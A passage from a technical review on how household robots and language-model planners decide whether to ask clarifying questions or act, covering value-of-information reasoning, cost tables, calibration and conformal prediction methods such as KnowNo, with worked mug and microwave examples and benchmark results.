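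In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to explore homes and ask questions of a user played by Google's Gemini model. To check how much the simulated user matters, they ran 50 of the tasks once with Gemini answering and once with a real person. The planner succeeded 29 times with Gemini and 27 times with the person, although the person's answers averaged 4.3 words and Gemini's 30.2. The additional failures came mainly from short answers that still fitted several objects. This is encouraging, but 50 tasks are too few to rule out a larger drop. Mi and colleagues also point out that their simulated user, unlike real people, never introduces a new goal halfway through a task. In the ambiguous tasks on a physical robot, the planner succeeded 55% of the time and asked an average of 0.55 questions per trial, so it asked nothing in at least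 45% of trials.

Another remedy is to train on conversations between people. Abrini and Chetouani used 21,000 conversations about photographs, and their model located the right object in 75.7% of cases when given the whole conversation. But every conversation contains at least one question, so they warn that a model trained on this collection will always ask a question, even when the instruction is clear.

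Chatbot research has studied difficult users more closely. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) includes simulated users who give vague or false answers or refuse to clarify. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), questioning strategies learned from imperfect simulated users still worked with real people. These participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, perhaps because they stopped once they felt they had said enough. The simulation had not been designed to predict this effect.

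These tests also leave out any earlier interactions between the robot and the user. The pairs in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment needed far fewer words after describing the same figures to each other several times. A household robot should likewise need to ask fewer questions over time, if it remembers which mug was "the mug" yesterday and notices when the user means a different one today.

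## Deciding whether to guess or to ask

A robot that asks good questions can still ask too many. If the user drinks from the blue mug nearly every morning, asking "Which mug?" wastes the user's time, even though the question is clear and the ambiguity is real. Under a rule from decision theory, the robot should ask only if the expected improvement from the answer outweighs the burden of asking. This rule depends on four assumptions.

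- *The robot has beliefs about what the user wants.* It gives each possibility a probability, such as 0.7 for the blue mug and 0.3 for the white one.
- *Mistakes have costs.* If either mug would do, no answer can improve the result.
- *Questions have costs.* The user has to stop, listen and reply, and the task waits in the meantime. If questions were free, the robot should ask whenever an answer might help.
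- *Answers are informative.* Hearing "blue" must make it more likely that the user wants the blue mug.

*Value of Information* (2026) turns this into a comparison that an assistant can make before each question. For a question with possible answers y, it comes to

net value = Σ p(y) · max E[U(a) | y] − max E[U(a)] − c

Here p(y) is the probability of hearing answer y, and E[U(a) | y] is how good the robot expects the result of action a to be once it has heard y. E[U(a)] is the same expectation without an answer, "max" takes the value for the best available action, and c is the penalty for asking. The first two terms together are the value of information. The robot asks the question when the net value is positive.

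The value of information differs from information gain, which measures only how much uncertainty an answer removes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of a travel assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the assistant choose a flight, whereas asking about an arrival deadline would help. More generally, *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that a question can't be worth asking for its information if the answer doesn't change the assistant's beliefs, its permissions or the merits of its actions.

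Huang and colleagues add that the agent must be able to use the answer. Asking the user for a colour doesn't help if the robot policy will choose the blue cup regardless of the answer, as the baseline in the AmbResVLM experiments usually did.

### Two mugs

Suppose the user assigns a penalty of 10 to bringing the wrong mug and 1 to asking a question. If the robot believes with probability 0.7 that the user wants the blue mug, taking it without asking has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 10 = 3. Asking has a penalty of 1 and always leads to the right mug, so the robot should ask. At a probability of 0.95, guessing has an expected penalty of only 0.5, so the robot should take the blue mug. It should also guess if a mistake is easy to undo. If the user is standing next to the robot and can swap the mugs, reducing the penalty for a mistake to 2, guessing has an expected penalty of 0.6 even at a probability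 of 0.7.

In general, the robot should ask which mug the user meant when (1 − p) × L > c, where p is the probability that its best guess is right, L is the harm from a wrong guess, and c is the inconvenience of asking. If L = 10 and c = 1, it should ask whenever p is below 0.9.

Now let the answer be wrong one time in ten, because the user misspeaks or the robot mishears.

| Belief in the blue mug | Cost of a mistake | Taking the blue mug now | Asking, answer always right | Asking, answer wrong one time in ten |
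|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 |

In the top row, asking is still better than guessing. If the user says "white", the probability of the white mug rises from 0.3 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79, so the robot switches to the white mug. Overall, it will still bring the wrong mug one time in ten after asking, which adds 1 to the expected loss from asking. The threshold for asking falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

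In the middle row, hearing "white" raises the probability of the white mug only to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) = 0.32. The robot should then take the blue mug whatever the user says, so asking gains nothing. But asking and then ignoring the reply would also be terrible service. A user who says "white" and gets the blue mug will be angrier than one whose robot guessed wrong without asking, yet the formula gives both outcomes the same penalty of 10.

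Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, worked out the same trade-off for a simulated robot that has just failed at a task. The robot can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question adds 3. The person gives the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. With these numbers, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. If the penalty for a question is 1, the threshold rises to 82%. At 6 it falls to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

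The six small open vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested did nothing like this. As the stated cost of a question rose from 1 to 10, three of them kept asking almost every time, and another stayed between 19% and 29%. Answers helped when the person named the cause in the terms the model had been given. But when the person said something like "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", one model's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54%. The value of an answer therefore depends partly on how well the robot can interpret it.

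### What the robot can know before it asks

Besides asking, a robot can base its belief of 0.7 on ordinary defaults or the user's past choices. Defaults are the easiest to use. A person who wants coffee wants it in a clean mug, and a robot that knows this can rule out most of the mugs in a kitchen. Past choices are more specific. If the user chose the blue mug on 14 of the last 20 mornings, 0.7 is a sensible starting point, although it is little help in predicting what a visitor wants.

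The room itself is evidence too, because people have usually arranged it to suit themselves. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, built an algorithm on this idea. For each set of preferences θ that a person might have, it asks how probable it is that someone with those preferences would have left the room in its present state s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), summed over all the pasts that end in s₀

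The robot then looks for the preferences that make the present state most likely. In one small simulated room, the instruction is to go to a purple door, and the shortest path runs through a vase. The person who lives there has been walking around for a while, and the vase is still intact. Someone who didn't care about vases would probably have broken it by now, so the robot infers that it should go around the vase. In another room, the robot has no instruction, but it finds a basket of apples beside some apple trees and concludes that the person wants apples picked.

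A simpler approach would be to penalise the robot for changing anything. That also saves the vase, but a robot trained this way won't pick apples, since picking them is a change.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the problem a great deal. They gave their robot an exact model of how its world works and chose by hand the features it considers, such as the number of broken vases. A real kitchen has far more features, and some of its arrangement is accidental. For example, the mug nearest the kettle may be the user's favourite or just the last one out of the dishwasher.

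### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models a robot that doesn't know its user's goal. In the model, now called an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the human wants, represented by a parameter θ that only the human can observe. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn about θ and the human has a reason to teach it, so the designer doesn't have to add learning or teaching as separate goals.

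Besides asking, the robot can watch, wait, or act and see how the human reacts. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a version in which the human's best move depends on what the robot currently believes. A user who knows that the robot expects the blue mug can say "the mug" to mean the blue one, and will say "the white one" if they want that instead. Hearing only "the mug" is therefore evidence that the user wants the blue one, much as Grice's maxim of quantity would suggest.

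This works only if the user roughly knows what the robot believes. The theory assumes that both players know the starting distribution over θ, but a real user may not know that the robot has been counting mugs.

### REVOIR and the breakfast test

Solving an assistance game exactly is impractical when goals and answers can be any sentence. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, approximate it with a method called REVOIR, which has a language model supply the beliefs, the questions and the imagined answers. For household tasks, the version that did best works like this:

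1. The model lists 16 preferences that the user may have, such as "prefers butter over oil", and gives each its own probability.
2. It proposes questions and imagines how users with different preferences would answer them.
3. For each imagined answer, it updates the probabilities, writes a plan and estimates what share of the user's preferences the plan would satisfy.
4. It compares the average of these estimates with the estimate for the plan it would carry out now. If the improvement is larger than the cost of the question, it asks. Otherwise it starts the task.

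Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on the benchmark from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025). An assistant must prepare breakfast for one of 16 invented users in a simulated home described entirely in text. Each user has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and five or six of them apply to a typical task. The instruction ("Prepare omelet for breakfast") mentions none of them. A language model plays the user and answers the assistant's questions, and the score is the share of relevant preferences that the breakfast satisfies. If the assistant never makes the omelet, it fails every preference about omelets.

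Patel and colleagues had already trained a model to ask better questions. They compared its actions with those of a second model that had access to the user's preferences. Where the two differed, they had the first model write a question that might help it predict the better action, and they kept the question for training if it did.

All the systems below use the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B:

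| System | Familiar users | New users | Questions to new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| REVOIR, beliefs about whole profiles, no examples | 35.0% | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| Reasons in words before each action | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained clarifier | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Asks before every action | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, with examples of users' preferences | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0 |
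| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 43% to 44% for the trained clarifier, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It even outperformed the system that asked before every action. Many of that system's questions were about things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

The figure for new users is fairer because the examples given to REVOIR described only other people. For "familiar" users, the examples included the user's own preferences, although they did not say which profile was the user's. For new users, the examples still raised the score from 49.5% to 56.0%. This is good evidence that defaults based on what people tend to want at breakfast help even before the robot has learned anything about the particular user.

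The table also suggests that good beliefs about the user's preferences contributed more to REVOIR's success than its rule for asking did. In the second row, REVOIR uses the same rule but keeps probabilities for whole profiles instead of for one preference at a time. It asked roughly as many questions as before and did no better than a model that simply reasons in words. The penalty for each question in this test was only 0.0005, on a scale where a perfect breakfast scores 1. REVOIR presumably stopped after two questions because it predicted almost no benefit from a third, so the test reveals little about how it would trade breakfast quality against a user's patience.

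A second experiment, on ambiguous factual questions, shows the effect of easy corrections more directly. With a smaller model and a generous allowance for long messages, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When the user could correct a wrong answer, it asked 2.6 and received 1.3 corrections. A method that kept asking until its uncertainty was low enough instead increased its questions from 3.9 to 9.9. Reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when given more effort to reason, and their answers didn't reliably improve, which is less encouraging for planners built on them.

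None of this work used cameras or a robot arm. REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it began to cook, whereas a robot would often do better to start boiling the water and ask about the milk later.

### How people make the same choice

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people ask questions as the theory recommends. They measured expected regret, which is how much a person loses on average by acting now instead of with full information. For the two mugs, with a belief of 0.7 and a penalty of 10 for a mistake, the expected regret is 3, the same as the value of a question that the user always answers correctly.

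In the first experiment, 125 people chose replies to questions such as "What drinks do you have?" They were most likely to ask what the customer wanted when they couldn't tell whether the customer was after a cocktail or a soft drink and the full list of drinks was long. When the list was short, they tended to recite all of it. Expected regret predicts this pattern, and a model based on it fitted the answers better than versions that ignored either the uncertainty or the length of the list.

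The second experiment is closer to a robot's situation. Another 120 people read instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask or to open a particular cabinet. A second cabinet raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but a third made no difference. Ratings for opening a particular cabinet fell by about 26 points with the second cabinet and by another 8 with the third. Tsvilodub and colleagues interpret this as two stages, in which any real doubt makes people consider asking and the degree of doubt affects how willing they are to act. Part of the second fall may occur because people willing to open any cabinet must divide that willingness among three.

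Higher stakes raised the rating for asking by only about 4 points, even though some scenarios involved opening the wrong cabinet and others breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People may ask out of habit whenever an instruction is unclear, or they may not take imagined risks very seriously. Either way, robot designers should not copy human habits where the stakes are high.

### How many questions people accept

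The formula needs a penalty for each question, and there is little evidence about its size. Patel and colleagues call 22 questions per breakfast "impractical and overwhelming", which is surely right but is a judgement, not a measurement. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not vary the penalty for asking.

User studies have mostly measured how people feel about a robot's questions and haven't established how many they will accept. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), a robot interrupted people during a task to ask about their goals. They rated it helpful and only slightly distracting, but not very comfortable to interact with. Strangers are less forgiving: when a robot in *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) asked passers-by for help out loud, 16 participants brought up rudeness, and two exclaimed "How rude!" on the spot. A household robot's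 questions are easier to justify because its user has just asked it for something.

The penalty for interrupting also depends on how recently the robot last asked a question. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot whose penalty is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. This is a sensible way to prevent a string of questions. But the robot weighs the penalty only against its uncertainty and ignores the harm a wrong guess could do, so when equally unsure, it would be as ready to ask about two kinds of tea as about two kinds of medicine.

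### When the costs are guesses

The confidence a robot needs before acting on a guess depends only on how many times worse a wrong mug is than a question. Ten is a rough estimate of that ratio, but a rough estimate is often enough. If the true ratio is anywhere between 5 and 20, the threshold lies between 0.8 and 0.95. A robot whose confidence is 0.7 should then ask, and one whose confidence is 0.97 should act. A more precise ratio is needed only when the robot's confidence falls between 0.8 and 0.95.

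Writing the costs down also makes them easy to change. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, presents a program that decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The operator fills in a table of costs, and the thresholds follow from it:

| | Clear instruction | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

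If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or ambiguous, the robot executes it when the probability that it is clear exceeds 5/6. If the doubt is whether the instruction is unsafe, that probability must exceed 18/19. An operator who finds that the robot asks too often can double the penalties for asking, which lowers the first threshold to 5/7 without retraining.

On written household instructions, CATWAY's decisions had an average cost of 0.28 by this table, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the simpler approaches. One of those approaches showed the language model the costs and let it decide. Pathak and Krishna's models also did not use the costs given in their prompts. A separate calculation should therefore compare the costs, with the language model supplying only the probabilities.

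### When the beliefs are wrong

Errors in a robot's confidence do more damage than errors in the penalties assigned to wrong guesses and questions. Suppose a wrong guess has a penalty of 10 and a question has a penalty of 1. A robot that is 95% sure the user means the blue mug, but is right only 70% of the time, expects to lose 0.5 per guess and actually loses 3 on average. It should ask, but it guesses because it underestimates this loss.

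The robot does worse still if the right possibility isn't on its list. If the user means a third mug in the next room, a robot that considers only the two on the counter will put all its probability on those and miscalculate the value of every question. REVOIR has this weakness because it can consider only preferences that its language model generates. It is less affected by wrong predictions of how the user will answer. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made their simulated user deflect a fifth of the questions with replies such as "I don't remember exactly", which REVOIR didn't account for, it kept most of its advantage.

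Shah and colleagues give an example of a robot forming a wrong belief with no sign of error. They moved the vase to a part of the room where the person never had reason to walk. Even a careless person would have left it intact there, so its condition was no evidence that the person cared about it. The algorithm treated this lack of evidence as a sign that broken vases hardly mattered to the person, and the robot walked straight through the vase on its way to the door.

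### Harm that the robot cannot undo

Some mistakes, like the one with the vase, cannot be undone. The formula can partly account for this. In REVOIR, the value of acting includes what the robot would learn from a correction afterwards, and for an irreversible action that part is zero. Designers can also raise the penalty for such mistakes. If a mistake has a penalty of 1,000 and a question still has a penalty of 1, the robot should ask unless it is more than 99.9% sure.

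But a threshold of 99.9% is useful only if the robot can tell 99.9% from 98%, and there is no sign that current systems can. CATWAY executed none of 142 unsafe test instructions. That is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2%, which is far too high if the mistake is giving someone the wrong medicine. Tsvilodub and colleagues also point out that different kinds of harm are hard to compare. An overlong answer wastes time, while a broken door may be beyond repair, and there is no obvious scale for measuring both.

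The alternative is a fixed limit that applies however much time guessing would save. Derner tried a version of CATWAY that forbids execution whenever the estimated probability of danger passes a set level. This removes the trade-off but still depends on an accurate estimate. It is safer to tie the rule to the action, so that the robot always confirms before handing over medicine or throwing away papers, regardless of its confidence.

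A rule that requires confirmation should cover only actions that are both irreversible and serious. Cracking an egg is irreversible, but a robot that asked before each one would be of little use in the kitchen. Someone has to list the serious actions, which still requires a rough judgment of how bad a mistake would be. Asking also takes time, and if a pan is on fire, the delay may do more harm than a wrong guess. Confirmation establishes what the user wants but doesn't make it safe. Derner's table therefore assigns a penalty of 2 to asking about an unsafe instruction, because an insistent user may persuade the robot to carry it out.

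For mugs and most of what a household robot does, the robot should weigh the expected downsides of guessing and asking, and its errors will be small and easy to correct. For the few actions on the list, it should always ask, because a needless question is a minor inconvenience and asking avoids having to trust the robot's probabilities.

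## Measuring how sure the robot is

The rule for whether to guess or ask needs a probability, such as 0.7 for the blue mug. This number comes from a language model or a robot policy, and it is often wrong. Engineers can try to correct it, or they can leave it unchanged and use cases with known answers to work out how far to trust it, as conformal prediction does.

### Confidence and calibration

A robot is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write this as P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, where C is the reported confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds. For example, 80% of attempts with 80% confidence should succeed. To measure miscalibration, researchers usually group attempts by confidence and average the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups. A robot that is always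 95% sure and right 70% of the time has a gap of 25 percentage points.

A robot needs more than calibrated confidence to decide when to ask. If it reports 70% confidence for every instruction and is right on 70% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which instructions are doubtful.

Language models can state their confidence when asked, but their answers may be unreliable. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence was not consistently more reliable than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. They also show that good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole task. If a robot is rightly 90% sure of each of two steps, its chance of getting both right can be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how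 often its errors occur together.

Robot policies have a further problem, because their probabilities are about movements. Zollo and Zemel tested four VLAs that predict movements as numbered steps, comparing the average probability of the chosen steps with success on LIBERO. This average was most informative roughly halfway through a task, which is too late to ask which bottle the user meant. After a failure the robot could not undo, a policy could still assign a high probability to its next movement. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced the calibration error, by up to about 40% for one of the policies. Policies that refine random noise into a trajectory, such as π0.5, don't provide these probabilities.

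### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction turns unreliable probabilities into a short list of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. For a robot planner it works like this:

1. *List candidate actions.* A language model writes several things the robot could do next and gives each a probability.
2. *Collect a calibration set.* People record N situations like those the robot will meet and mark the right action in each.
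3. *Score each case.* The score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action, so a high score means that the model did badly.
4. *Find the threshold.* The operator chooses an error budget ε, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
5. *Build the prediction set.* In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
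6. *Act or ask.* If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and the error budget is 10%. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the operator takes the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.78, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.22. Now a user says "Put the bowl in the microwave", and there are two bowls on the counter:

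| Option | Probability | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.40 | Yes |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.08 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.04 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the first option had a probability of 0.80, no other could reach the 0.22 threshold, so the robot would act without asking.

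The method works because the new situation's score, though still unknown, is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking if it comes from the same source as the other 19. The set contains the right option when this score is no higher than the threshold. That is true in 18 of the 20 places, so the chance that the set contains the right option is 90%.

This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model gets high scores on the calibration cases, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often. A very small calibration set has a similar effect. With fewer than nine cases and a 10% budget, the position calculated in step 4 is past the end of the list, so the robot has to keep every option.

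### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) brought conformal prediction to robots that plan in language. Its system, KnowNo, is the source of the microwave example, in which only the plastic bowl is safe to heat. A language model writes four options, and the program adds "an option not listed here" as a fifth. The model is then given the five options as a multiple-choice question, and KnowNo uses the probability it assigns to each letter.

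The letters matter because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. When Ren and colleagues used sentence probabilities for instructions such as "put a few blocks in the green bowl", the robot asked every time. When they used letter probabilities instead, it asked 79% of the time.

Ren and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on 400 situations and tested it on two real robots. An arm sorted toy food by a user's tastes, about which the planner had only partial information, and a mobile robot fetched and put away things in an office kitchen. The comparison method, which is not calibrated, adds options from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a set threshold. They tuned that threshold so that the method produced the same share of correct plans as KnowNo.

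| Task and method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, uncalibrated total | – | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, never asks | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, uncalibrated total | – | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo's plans met both targets, but the robot asked a lot of questions. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a household robot would probably ask less often. The robot also asked more with a weaker model, as the theory predicts. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters whatever they stood for, KnowNo still planned correctly 87% of the time but needed help in 86% of cases.

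In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan more often than it completed the task, by 11 percentage points, because its movements succeeded only about 86% of the time. KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry out that plan, which is a large assumption for general-purpose policies. If π0.5 executed KnowNo's kitchen plans at its RoboLab success rate of 28%, the robot would complete about a quarter of its tasks.

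An instruction can also be ambiguous when the set contains only one option. In one kitchen trial, the user said "Put the soda in the drawer", with a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and two drawers below. KnowNo kept only "open the top drawer and put the coke in it". That happened to be what the user wanted, so the trial counted as a success even though the robot hadn't asked a question. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice of drawer to the language model's bias towards top drawers.

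### Unclear instructions and incapable policies

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) removes KnowNo's assumption by choosing among movements that the policy has proposed. In this method, called uncertainty-aware policy steering, the policy first produces ten possible movement sequences. A world model, trained to predict how the scene will change, then generates images of what each sequence would lead to. The policy continues each sequence from the last predicted image until it covers a whole stage of the task, such as grasping or placing.

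A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, for example "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole." The program merges identical descriptions and adds "none of the above". A second vision-language model, the verifier, gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction produces the set. The robot has three possible responses:

- If one movement remains, it carries it out.
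- If several options remain, it asks the user what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls, and it later learns from the correction.

The third response is for a clear instruction that the policy can't carry out. Asking "Left or right?" is useless if every movement the policy proposes would drop the block.

Verifiers tend to be overconfident, and this matters even though conformal prediction can compensate for it, because the robot then asks too many questions. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the verifier first list what the user might intend, θ, and then judge the outcomes under each intention:

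P(option) = Σ P(option | θ) · P(θ | instruction)

In their example, the user says "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten predicted outcomes put it in the right hole. When asked directly, the verifier strongly favours the right hole because no prediction uses another hole. Suppose the verifier instead assigns a probability of 0.6 to the user being right-handed and 0.4 to the user being left-handed. The right hole then gets 0.6 and "none of the above" gets 0.4, since no predicted outcome suits a left-handed user. With a threshold of 0.22, both options remain, so the robot asks for clarification.

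A task with several stages also needs stricter calibration. If the robot keeps the right option 85% of the time at each of three stages, and the errors are independent, it keeps the right option at all three only 61% of the time. Yuan and colleagues follow KnowNo in scoring a whole sequence by its worst stage. If the worst stage passes the threshold, every stage does, so the 85% applies to the complete task.

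They calibrated on 80 scenarios with a target of 85%. On a real arm, one task was to put a cup in one of two bins, and in simulation the robot had to fit a nut on a peg facing one of two ways. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

| System | Cup, clear instruction | Cup, ambiguous | Nut, clear instruction | Nut, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | 45% | 25% |
| Uncalibrated verifier | 80% | 50% | 65% | 0% |
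| Calibrated verifier, with questions | 85% | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| The same after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% | 70% | 65% |

Calibrating the verifier and asking questions helped with ambiguous instructions but made little difference with clear ones. In the cup trials with ambiguous instructions, the uncalibrated verifier carried out a wrong action 40% of the time, and the calibrated one did so 10% of the time. In simulation, the uncalibrated verifier never succeeded on ambiguous instructions, mainly because it asked for unnecessary help in 60% of the trials.

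These success rates exclude justified requests for help, so they understate how often the calibrated system responded correctly. If those requests count as correct, the version that had not yet learned from corrections responded correctly in 90% of the cup trials and 80% of the nut trials. With only 20 trials per condition, both results are consistent with the 85% target.

The method also sets a strict standard for when the robot can act without asking. KnowNo needs only one acceptable option in its set, so the robot can bring any drink to a user who asks for "something to drink". Yuan and colleagues require every acceptable option to be in the set, so that the robot doesn't guess an unstated preference. But their list of ambiguous instructions includes "move the cup into any bin so the table is usable", which explicitly leaves the choice of bin to the robot, so a question about it would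 be a nuisance.

Their guarantee assumes that the predicted images match what would really happen and that the descriptions are correct. It therefore replaces an assumption about the policy's skill with one about the world model's accuracy. The new assumption is easier to defend for tasks involving cups than for precise insertion, where Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their world model struggled.

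### Uncertainty in the movements themselves

Both methods need a language model that can choose among described options, while *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) uses only the policy's own movement predictions. Its policy is π0-FAST, which also predicts each action chunk as a series of numbered steps, or tokens. *INSIGHT* computes four measures of uncertainty for each token, including entropy. A small network uses the whole series to estimate whether the robot needs help at that moment.

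They trained the network either on a person's labels of every moment when the robot's next movement would not advance the task, or only on which attempts had succeeded. For comparison, they used conformal prediction to set a threshold on average entropy, aiming to miss at most 20% of the moments when the robot needed help. The changed scenes contained moved or unfamiliar objects.

| Method | Familiar scenes: accuracy | Familiar scenes: needed help detected | Changed scenes: accuracy | Changed scenes: needed help detected |
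|---|---|---|---|---|
| *INSIGHT*, every moment marked | 88.7% | 78.4% | 68.6% | 42.7% |
| *INSIGHT*, success or failure only | 76.2% | 18.5% | 59.2% | 9.6% |
| Conformal threshold on entropy | 48.4% | 81.8% | 49.9% | 74.8% |

In familiar scenes, the conformal threshold met its guarantee and detected over 80% of the cases where the robot needed help, but about two-thirds of the requests it triggered were unnecessary. A robot can meet a guarantee about missed cases even with a poor signal if it asks for help all the time. *INSIGHT* was much more selective, although its detection rate fell by almost half when the scenes changed.

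*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also reports that a trained predictor of uncertainty works better than raw entropy. However, asking just as often but at random moments lowered the success rate by only 6.5 percentage points, so much of the benefit in that study came from getting help at all.

These signals are suited to detecting a bad grasp, but they don't show what is wrong. They can also indicate full confidence in a movement when the robot is reaching for the wrong mug.

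### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees that the set will contain the right option at least 1 − ε of the time, on average, over new situations from the same source as the calibration set. For a robot to complete tasks at that rate, the user must also answer correctly and the robot must be able to carry out the plan.

The usual guarantee is an average taken partly over possible calibration sets, so it may not hold for a particular set. With 19 cases and an allowed error rate of 10%, about one calibration set in twelve produces a threshold that keeps the right option less than 80% of the time. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the guarantee's clinical relevance for this reason. KnowNo uses 400 cases and a slightly stricter threshold, so that the target holds for 99% of the calibration sets that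 the researchers might have drawn.

The conformal prediction guarantee is an average over easy and hard instructions. If nine instructions in ten are clear and the robot keeps the right option for 95% of them, it can reach 90% overall while keeping the right option for only 45% of the unclear ones. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) tries to reduce this limitation.

The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the cases in which the robot acts without asking. In the kitchen, KnowNo chose a wrong plan in 13% of trials and acted without asking in 33%. If all the errors happened when it didn't ask, it would have been wrong in 39% of those trials. The real figure may be much lower, but the guarantee doesn't rule out an error rate that high.

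The 90% attached to a prediction set describes how often the method's sets contain the right answer over many instructions. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a 95% set of two diseases as meaning that the patient has one of the two with 95% probability. This is too strong, because a guarantee about coverage is different from a belief, as *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) argues. With a threshold of 0.22, for example, five options at 0.20 each leave an empty set, which cannot contain the right answer. The 90% therefore can't serve as the probability for this particular bowl in the rule for weighing mistakes against questions.

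### A new home, a new user and a false premise

A robot calibrated in one kitchen loses the guarantee when it is moved to another, because the new situations come from a different source. In the *INSIGHT* experiments, the entropy threshold was meant to detect at least 80% of the times the robot needed help, but it detected only 74.8% once the objects had changed. In tests on image classification, *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) found that the standard method missed its target in some of 100 new environments. Calibrating for the worst environment fixed this but kept far too many options, so a robot calibrated this way would ask too many questions.

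Ren and colleagues suggest collecting calibration data in the user's own home. Labelling 400 examples took them an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones. Few buyers would do that before using their robot, so a manufacturer would probably have to start with data from many homes and add cases as the user corrects the robot.

The guarantee can fail for a new user even if nothing in the room changes. The calibration set records what certain people meant by certain words. If nearly all of them meant the top drawer when they said "the drawer", the robot will learn that it can safely keep only that option. Someone who always means the middle drawer will get the wrong one every time, and the robot won't ask. New users may also answer the robot's questions less accurately, and Terashima and colleagues point out that KnowNo assumes every answer is correct. If a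 robot asks a question on 60% of its instructions and one answer in ten is wrong, its success rate can fall by up to 6 percentage points.

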